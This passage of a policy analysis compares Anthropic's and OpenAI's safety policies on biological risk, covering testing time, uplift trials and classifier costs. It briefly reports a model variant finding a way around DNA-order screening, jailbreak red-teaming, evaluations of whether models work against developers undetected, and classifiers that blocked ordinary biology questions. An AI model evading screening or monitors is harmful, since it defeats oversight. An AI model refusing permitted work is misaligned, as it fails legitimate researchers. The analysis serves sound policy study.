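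Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and this time Anthropic named its competitors as a reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said that it could not commit alone to the industry-wide list.

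Anthropic also wrote that this situation had not yet arisen, and kept that sentence in the July version. By its own account, it gave up the pledge in anticipation of careless rivals rather than in response to a particular one.

Anthropic described its earlier policy as binding whatever other developers did, but in a 2024 footnote it had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards because of a rival. The change in principle was therefore smaller than that description suggests. But the default reversed in February 2026. Anthropic previously had to pause unless it could justify an exception, and now it has to pause only if particular conditions apply.

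Anthropic also gave reasons other than rivalry for rewriting its policy. It wrote that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a future threshold, and that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within Anthropic, considered specific commitments a mistake in themselves and preferred ambitious goals, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). If Anthropic held all these views, it might have rewritten its policy even with weaker competitors, though it would have had less reason to make a pause depend on them.

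The Indian Express also reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This overstates the policy, which did not require a pause in that case but did not rule one out. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised the text to make clear that it can pause whenever it sees fit.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining commitments about rivals are in Appendix A of the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest, describes three scenarios:

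| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
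| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. The definition doesn't consider biological capabilities, so a model could be extremely useful to someone designing a pathogen and still not meet it. Until the definition is met, only the general upleveling scenario can apply to biological safeguards, and it is the only scenario that doesn't require a delay.

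In the appendix, Anthropic makes no promise for the case in which it has close competitors and at least one of them is careless. This situation was the company's original worry, and Anthropic already has close competitors. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

When Anthropic is ahead, its promise closely resembles what the leader does in the race models, which is to use its lead for safety work but not delay beyond it. If Anthropic had a three-month lead but needed five months to make a convincing case that its model was safe, it would have to wait only while the lead remained significant, which would be three months at most. Once the competitor caught up, the obligation to wait would end, even though the safety case was unfinished.

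The two companies' policies also differ when a company can't tell what its rivals are doing. OpenAI must confirm that a rival has been careless before it relaxes anything, so its strict rules would remain. Anthropic would be free to continue, because it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. Since companies see little of each other's testing, this difference could matter more than the wording of any single scenario.

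The Swedish news item *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 19 November 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, but doesn't identify the part.

### What happened to the biological safeguards

Anthropic sets out its biological plans in a table that separates the company's own intentions from its recommendations to the industry. In condensed form:

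| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the model or by stealing its weights |
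| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses; identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on them | The same argument for well-funded and well-staffed groups, probably with security close to RAND SL4 |

SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. It describes a system that can probably withstand most routine operations by the world's most capable state hacking agencies.

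The February rewrite removed no protections against known weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain the ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and it expects to meet its own industry-wide standard, though it doesn't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For novel weapons, it will extend the same kind of protection to more uses. The higher security standard, which might prevent a state or a well-funded group from obtaining the model, is now only a recommendation.

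The existing biological safeguards stayed, but the stronger future ones, which the earlier policy would have required, became conditional. In March 2025, version 2.1 had added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. A model that crossed it would have needed safeguards stronger than ASL-3, and under the pledge then in force, Anthropic could not have deployed it until those safeguards were ready, unless it invoked the footnote about rivals.

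Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel weapons. In February 2026 the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team create a weapon with effects far beyond those of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May, the effects need only be comparable to those of COVID-19, which brings more models under the threshold. But the model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which excludes some models. Anthropic said the new wording follows the actual threat more closely, and did not cite competitors as a reason for the change.

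Meanwhile, Anthropic has continued to work on the safeguards it kept. In February 2026 it aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, using an automated system. Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded, and finding more weaknesses helps only if the company then fixes them. Still, this work suggests that Anthropic has not used its new freedom to let its biological safeguards lapse.

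### A rival releases an unprotected model

To see how the two policies differ, suppose that a rival releases, without safeguards, a model that can help a team of experts design a new pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic are each developing a model with the same ability.

If OpenAI's model reached Critical in biology, the company would ordinarily have to stop developing it until it had specified adequate safeguards, and then put them in place. If a rival had already released a model publicly without safeguards, OpenAI could consider using the competitor clause. Confirming the facts might be simple, since OpenAI's own testers could question the rival's model. The requirement to be more protective than the rival would barely constrain OpenAI, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none. A public announcement would be embarrassing but possible.

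The remaining judgement, about overall risk, is made by OpenAI, the company that wants to release the model. If the rival's model is open-weight, nobody can recall it, and OpenAI could argue that attackers already have what they need. That argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is easier to use, makes fewer mistakes or reaches many more people. If the rival offers its model only through its own service, it could add safeguards a week later, and the condition that OpenAI stay more protective should then require OpenAI to strengthen its own again.

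If Anthropic's model crossed the threshold for novel weapons while a rival's model was unprotected, Anthropic would apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to a wider range of biological uses. It would not have to reach SL4, and both requirements would be the same without the rival. None of the scenarios in Appendix A would require a delay, assuming that neither company's model meets the definition of "highly capable". The rival would also have no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy.

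Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors while the risk from the whole industry is high, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major part, the chief executive can approve the report only with the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors.

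| | No comparable rival model | A rival has released an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt development until it has specified Critical safeguards | May lower its requirements on four conditions |
| Anthropic | ASL-3-strength protections for more uses; SL4 only recommended | The same, with extra explanation and approval if it relies on the comparison |

OpenAI's policy is therefore stricter than Anthropic's when rivals are careful, but it can weaken more when they aren't. Anthropic sets a lower minimum for biological safeguards, which a rival's release doesn't reduce. Which policy protects the public better depends on how likely a rival is to be careless, and Anthropic rewrote its policy because it thought this was likely.

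### How small additions add up

Both policies use the idea of marginal risk, which is reasonable for a single decision. Blocking answers that attackers can easily get elsewhere may prevent little harm and will inconvenience legitimate biologists.

Small increases in risk can add up when several companies reason this way. Suppose that one unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by 1 percentage point. A second developer calculates that dropping its own safeguards would add only 0.1 points, because most would-be attackers would use the first model anyway, and decides that this increase is not meaningful. If four more developers do the same, the total rises to 1.5 points, though each later developer added only a tenth of the original risk. The same reasoning makes safeguards hard to restore. If the first developer repairs its model, each of the other five can still cite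 the remaining four to justify leaving its own model unprotected.

OpenAI's fourth condition prevents part of this. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they blocked just over 40%, but a rival with the same clause could not then cite OpenAI to justify going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. Two companies bound by such a clause therefore can't take turns undercutting each other. However, a rival without the clause can keep weakening its safeguards, and each time it does, OpenAI may weaken its own further. The least careful developer then sets the standard, which is the outcome Anthropic hoped to avoid.

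A rival's open-weight model lowers the clause's minimum standard the most, because users can remove most of the model's safeguards. Once such a model reaches High capability in biology, the requirement to be "more protective than the other developer" rules out very little, and the limit on weakening safeguards depends almost entirely on the estimate of overall risk.

Neither company's measure of danger depends on its rivals. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the help available from 2021 tools. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model doesn't count as less dangerous when competitors release similar ones. The company must still report that it has crossed the threshold, and rivals' actions can change only how it responds.

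### Broken promises and imitation

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the pledge. But he argues that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that abandoning them makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. Mutual caution depends partly on trust, so a company that drops a promise because its rivals might be careless also gives them reason to doubt its next promise.

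Anthropic could reply that a promise it didn't expect to keep was a poor basis for trust, and that in the new policy it is more honest about what it will do. This is a fair defence of the announcement, but a less convincing one of the new text, which Anthropic can revise again with its board's approval. In a second post, thezvi calls version 3 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and doubts that anything in it would bind the company in an important case. That judgement fits the rules on novel weapons better than the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections, for which it seems too sweeping because the promise is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach.

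Mowshowitz also reports that outsiders worry other companies will follow Anthropic, on the reasoning that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, no one else should have to. The companies do copy one another. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Conditional commitments could likewise spread to other companies and into law.

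Anthropic hopes to influence the industry in the other direction by setting an example and advocating common rules. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company intends to publish proposals on the pace of AI research by January 15, 2027. If regulators made the measures in the industry-wide column of Anthropic's table compulsory, the loss of the unilateral pledge would matter much less.

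### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers

Google DeepMind divided its policy in this way before Anthropic did, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would achieve little unless every relevant developer adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This was looser than OpenAI's clause because it did not require Google DeepMind to confirm what a rival had done, announce a change or stay more protective.

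Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Read literally, that wording excludes a model that merely matches what a rival has already released. This threshold needs no separate clause about competitors, because a rival's release can keep a model below it from the start. The threshold therefore lacks the protection of a fixed baseline like OpenAI's.

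Chinese developers affect these policies even though METR's comparison included no Chinese policy. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety measures applies only if every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If one Chinese developer reached that level without showing its safety work, the promise would not apply, even if every American company had made its case.

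## Testing time and the slowness of biological evaluation

A developer has to find out what a model can do before it knows which safeguards its safety policy requires. Since 2025, testers have complained that they get less and less time to test models. If competition is the reason, it could weaken biological safeguards without any company changing its policy.

### Reports of shorter testing

According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares the days allowed for testing a model called o3 with the six months GPT-4 received before its release in March 2023.

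The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes one person familiar with the testing of o3 as saying that the company wanted the technology out sooner because there was more demand for it. That reason would apply even to a company without rivals. GPT-4's six months of testing is also a long baseline for comparison. OpenAI had few close competitors at the time, but it was also looking for many of these dangers for the first time, so rivalry may not explain the whole difference.

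The report measured testing time in calendar days, not what testers missed. But it also cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, which suggests that extra time can reveal more risks.

OpenAI had promised to train its models further on specialised data to test how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as making a biological weapon. These tests need custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times also found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models, and the safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but for no newer model. This is stronger evidence than a short testing window because it concerns a specific biological test that OpenAI didn't run on its best models.

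In July 2026, some testers were still complaining, telling Axios for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The article doesn't name these testers, the companies or the models. The reporter attributes the short windows to American companies racing to get models to market, but Lawrence Chan, previously of METR and the only former tester quoted on the cause, blames them on companies granting access voluntarily.

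The firmest figures on testing time come from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes what SecureBio disclosed about GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but it then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside testing that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

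Five months earlier, SecureBio had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April. The Astra window was a little shorter, but two tests from one organisation are too few to establish a trend. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. These accounts are good evidence that testing windows are now short. The claim that they have shrunk relies more on testers' memories, and the claim that competition caused this relies mostly on the anonymous sources from 2025.

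### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, when they release a major model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available, and described the earlier release as experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card the following month.

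None of the three companies gave competition as the reason. Observers inferred it because all three were releasing models in quick succession. A company that published no report may still have run the tests. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added nothing dangerous to what the company's other models could do, but without a report outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for that.

Late reports are a bigger problem when testing is rushed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares what developers disclose about their chemical and biological tests. It argues for sharing more detail with a wider pool of reviewers because pre-deployment testing is sometimes done under significant time constraints. Reviewers who read a full report after launch can still catch a badly designed test, but not if the report comes out after the next model or, as with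 some Chinese developers, has no biological results.

### What automation can speed up

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that it had automated many of its tests and could therefore finish sooner. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Days later OpenAI wrote this approach into its revised Preparedness Framework. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the framework relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by in-depth reviews.

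The reply is convincing for question benchmarks. Software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, so a company that once needed weeks may be able to test just as thoroughly in hours. Automation also lets developers test early versions of a model during training. A former OpenAI employee objected to relying on these versions because they can differ from the model released to the public. OpenAI maintained that the two were nearly identical.

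But automation doesn't help much where the slow part is a person or a living cell. In cybersecurity, a model that breaks into a test network has done something very close to the real harm, and the tester can see the result the same day. Advice about a virus is only text, and somebody has to follow it in a laboratory to find out whether it is useful. Cells take days to grow, and a beginner may need several attempts at each step.

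For years developers could avoid slow biological evaluations. If a model did worse than experts on a biology benchmark, it probably couldn't replace an expert's help, so a quick test was enough to rule out the danger. That shortcut has stopped working (METR, 2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score can't rule out danger, but it doesn't establish danger either, because a lack of knowledge may not be what holds beginners back.

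In a week of testing, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on its tests of knowledge. The model also did well on tasks that require several steps with software tools, though those results were less conclusive. SecureBio's later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a launch candidate that beat every previously tested model on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It also describes a variant that found a way around certain systems for screening DNA orders, though the method would be inconvenient for an attacker in practice. These findings are useful, but they don't show how much better a person in a laboratory would do with one of these models than without it.

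### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help, not how well their safeguards worked.

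Each participant worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the results.

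Hong and colleagues' main preregistered measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). This shows no sign of uplift (p = 0.759), but successes were so few that two more in the LLM group would have given it the higher success rate.

The groups differed more on single tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). The LLM group also got further on average. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

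After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model to use all of this information. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them, but a modest benefit is most likely. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives some assurance that there was no large effect.

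That assurance is weaker than it sounds for the full sequence. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group would complete the sequence. So few people did that the trial had only a 73% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the odds of success had tripled, and a 36% chance if they had doubled. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate, but they also made some things easier than an attacker would find them. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials and never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project.

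### Why the models helped so little

Many biologists had expected the obstacle to be tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by watching and practising, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. The trial gives this some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the cloning task, and that the LLM group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones.

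How long the trial's result stays valid depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better model in 2026 would help them little more than one from 2025. If the model's inaccurate answers misled them, each improvement in accuracy could make success more likely. The transcript analysis makes the trial a less reliable guide to current models, and the 2025 result can't be corrected for this without another trial.

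Models of the same generation helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, worked on many written questions, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and typically did one long task each under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

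Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues also had scores on four of the task sets from experts who worked without LLMs, and the novices with LLMs beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't establish that a novice with a model would beat an expert who took more time. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that participants prompted the models poorly or trusted the wrong answers. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards in place at the time.

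The lowest plausible effect in Zhang and colleagues' study, 2.63, is just above the highest in Hong and colleagues', 2.62. The two teams measured different things, so the 0.01 difference means little, but the gap between the results for written and physical work is large. A developer would have concluded that its models gave beginners a great deal of help if it had run only the computer tasks, but little if it had run only the laboratory trial. Only the computer-based study is of a kind that might fit into a release schedule, and even that took about two months for the ten participants who did the written questions.

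### A trial against the release calendar

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August, but by then the trial had only weeks or days left.

The trial's results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost 34 weeks after its first session. By comparison, the median time a model held first place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was about seven weeks. At that rate, the top model would have changed four or five times between the start of the trial and its publication. Preparation took even longer. According to METR's account, the work took four people's full attention for over a year and cost $1.9 million.

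A second trial would go faster, since the tasks and methods now exist, and a developer could see results before they were published. But the laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so even a willing developer could not fit the trial into that time.

Competition is only part of the reason developers don't hold back every model for eight months, since even a monopolist would hesitate to do so. It matters more for tests of intermediate length, such as the four-week tests that AEF-1 often considers necessary. If an American developer skips such a test for fear of being overtaken, it is more likely to be worried about another American company than about China.

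METR's post proposes running the slow tests on a schedule separate from model releases. About twice a year, companies or government institutes would run a large trial with several models at once and use its results to check whether the quick benchmarks are still predictive. Each new model would then need only the benchmarks. Adding a model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place, and with a pooled trial, no company would have to wait while its rivals released models. AI companies already shared part of the cost of the 2025 trial through the Frontier Model Forum, a body they set up.

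### Testing by permission

Outside testers have no right to see a model before its release. NPR notes that no law requires developers to use them and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies therefore have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Chan similarly told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side."

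The access a company gives outside testers limits what they can find. According to Axios, several testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much each can use it, so they run out of access before they finish testing. The company also chooses which version to provide. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter switched off, so the results can't show whether the filter would stop an attacker.

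Relying on AI companies for access may also limit what testers say. METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because they give it access to unreleased models and to computing power it doesn't fully pay for, though it takes no other payment from them. A tester that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model, and there are a few dozen such organisations in the world, so a company could replace it with a more agreeable one. This doesn't prove that any tester has softened a finding. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had given it less time than agreed, which a tester anxious to please would have left out. SecureBio's rules, which build on AEF-1, commit it to the same principles in every assessment, so its disclosures depend less on how it feels about a particular client.

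In autumn 2026 some companies began to offer closer access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations on 16 November. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

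Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. They do little for biology so far, because the first assessments concern whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would detect this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, mainly because a model can cause trouble inside the company before then. That reason doesn't apply to misuse by outsiders after release, but earlier access would still help biological testers, who could start slow work months before launch instead of in the last week.

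### Would a longer test have changed the safeguards?

A shorter test weakens protection only if the longer one would have led the developer to do something different. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon, and that a one-week test catches 60% of such models and a four-week test catches 90%. A developer that adds safeguards only after a positive test would have an 8% chance of releasing a dangerous model without them if it used the short test, and a 2% chance if it used the long one. For a developer that adds safeguards whatever the result, the chance is zero with either test.

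The largest American developers have moved towards the second approach. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections a month before the laboratory trial began, as a precaution, without proof that its model needed them. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk when they saw the trial's results, so the results would have been an argument for weaker safeguards if they had been available then.

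Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions. In August the company cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%, Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic said at the time that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The classifiers were already on at launch, but a longer trial beforehand could have helped the company decide which questions were safe to unblock. Without one, it had to rely on benchmarks and expert judgement.

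Time matters more when testing the safeguards themselves. If testing ends after one week, it will miss a jailbreak that a red-teamer would have found in the third, and attackers may find it before the developer can fix it. Turning on a classifier as a precaution doesn't remove this danger, because the company may still not know where the classifier fails. Cutting this kind of test therefore weakens protection even at a careful company, though a developer that keeps looking for jailbreaks after launch can fix some of those it missed.

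Time also matters near the higher thresholds, where a model might help a team of experts design a new weapon. A false negative there would be serious, because the existing safeguards were built for a lesser threat and a Critical result in biology would halt development under OpenAI's policy. The tests are also weakest there. METR explains in its post that a trial with experts would be much harder to run than the one with novices, because experts are hard to recruit and nobody has agreed on what counts as success in designing something new. SecureBio had four days with Astra and reduced its plans to fit. NPR doesn't report that any test SecureBio dropped would have changed Astra's safeguards, but dropping a test could affect the safeguards for a model of this kind.

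METR's plan for twice-yearly trials depends on companies being able to correct a mistake after release. If a trial in March finds that a model released in January needs stronger safeguards, the company can add them then, and the public has faced a higher risk for two months. The post recommends building the safeguards beforehand, since classifiers can take a team of engineers months to develop. The plan doesn't cover releases that a company can't take back, such as those of open-weight models.

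## What biological safeguards cost a developer, and why developers add them

Biological safeguards take computing power and staff time, whether a developer adds them because of a test result or as a precaution. They can also delay a release and turn away some paying customers. Even a monopolist would bear most of these costs, but competition increases them because a customer who is refused can ask another company the same question. If safeguards stayed expensive, competition should weaken them. Since 2025, however, some of these costs have fallen sharply, and the largest American developers have added biological safeguards while still competing.

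### Computing, false refusals and staff

A classifier runs whenever anyone uses the model, so its cost grows with the business. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow. Under these rules its model, Claude, should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first version, from 2025, with its replacement:

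| | First version (now history) | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One, in a bug bounty programme | None, in 1,700 hours of attempts |

A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for customers would have paid $237 million for the first version of the safeguard and about $10 million for its replacement. Anthropic's researchers conceded that the first version's cost had made it hard to deploy.

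Most of the saving comes from checking in stages. A probe, which tests the model's internal calculations using very little computing, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because it only triggers a closer look. Anthropic had also tried running a larger classifier of this kind on every exchange. That more than halved successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the peer-reviewed paper on the system, reports that the staged version needs a fortieth of that extra computing.

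A universal jailbreak is a single method of getting a model to answer many dangerous questions. To count as one in the paper's test, a method had to get answers to all eight target questions, in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. No tester achieved this, but the testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means that a model refuses one harmless request in 2,000, but biologists get far more than their share of these refusals. If 1% of all requests concerned biology and every mistaken refusal were among them, the model would wrongly refuse one biology request in 20. The rate can also rise from one model to the next. In older figures from *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, while Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before it, refused 0.05%.

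The 1,700 hours of red-teaming amount to less than a year's work for one person, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But red-teaming is only part of the labour. Anthropic's May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections also lists outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and staff who vet users by hand. A company of Anthropic's size can afford all this, but a start-up with 50 people would find it much harder, so these costs are probably hardest for the developers trying to catch up.

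### Blocking more in order to release sooner

Delay is harder to measure, but Anthropic has described one case in which it accepted a less precise safeguard to release a model sooner. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately had a classifier send almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model, a switch the company calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while researchers taught the classifier to tell harmless questions from dangerous ones.

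Hurry led here to crude safeguards that affected legitimate users, rather than the thin safeguards it is usually expected to produce. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation, reported that Fable 5 fell back to the older model when he typed "hello", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers at a launch that Anthropic had promoted partly on the model's value for drug discovery.

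Haste did more damage to another safeguard in the same model. Anthropic also restricted requests about building advanced AI. The biological fallback was visible to users from the start, but at first Anthropic did not tell them when this other restriction applied. In an apology that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the company said that it could ship an invisible safeguard quickly, whereas a visible one takes time to make robust because users can probe it. Anthropic made the restriction visible within days.

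Customers then pushed for looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to loosen some safeguards after complaints about refusals, as it prepared to go public. By then the August update had cut biological fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1, released in September, partly as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards.

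Anthropic says the August update mainly shrank a safety margin of blocked requests that were very likely harmless, and that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and dual-use requests, meaning those that could serve either medicine or a weapon. But as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out, someone can divide a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks, and a narrower classifier makes that easier. Anthropic's post gives the fall in blocked requests but no figure for dangerous requests that get through. The update plausibly weakened protection somewhat, and if it did, customers rather than a named rival caused it.

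### Customers who go elsewhere

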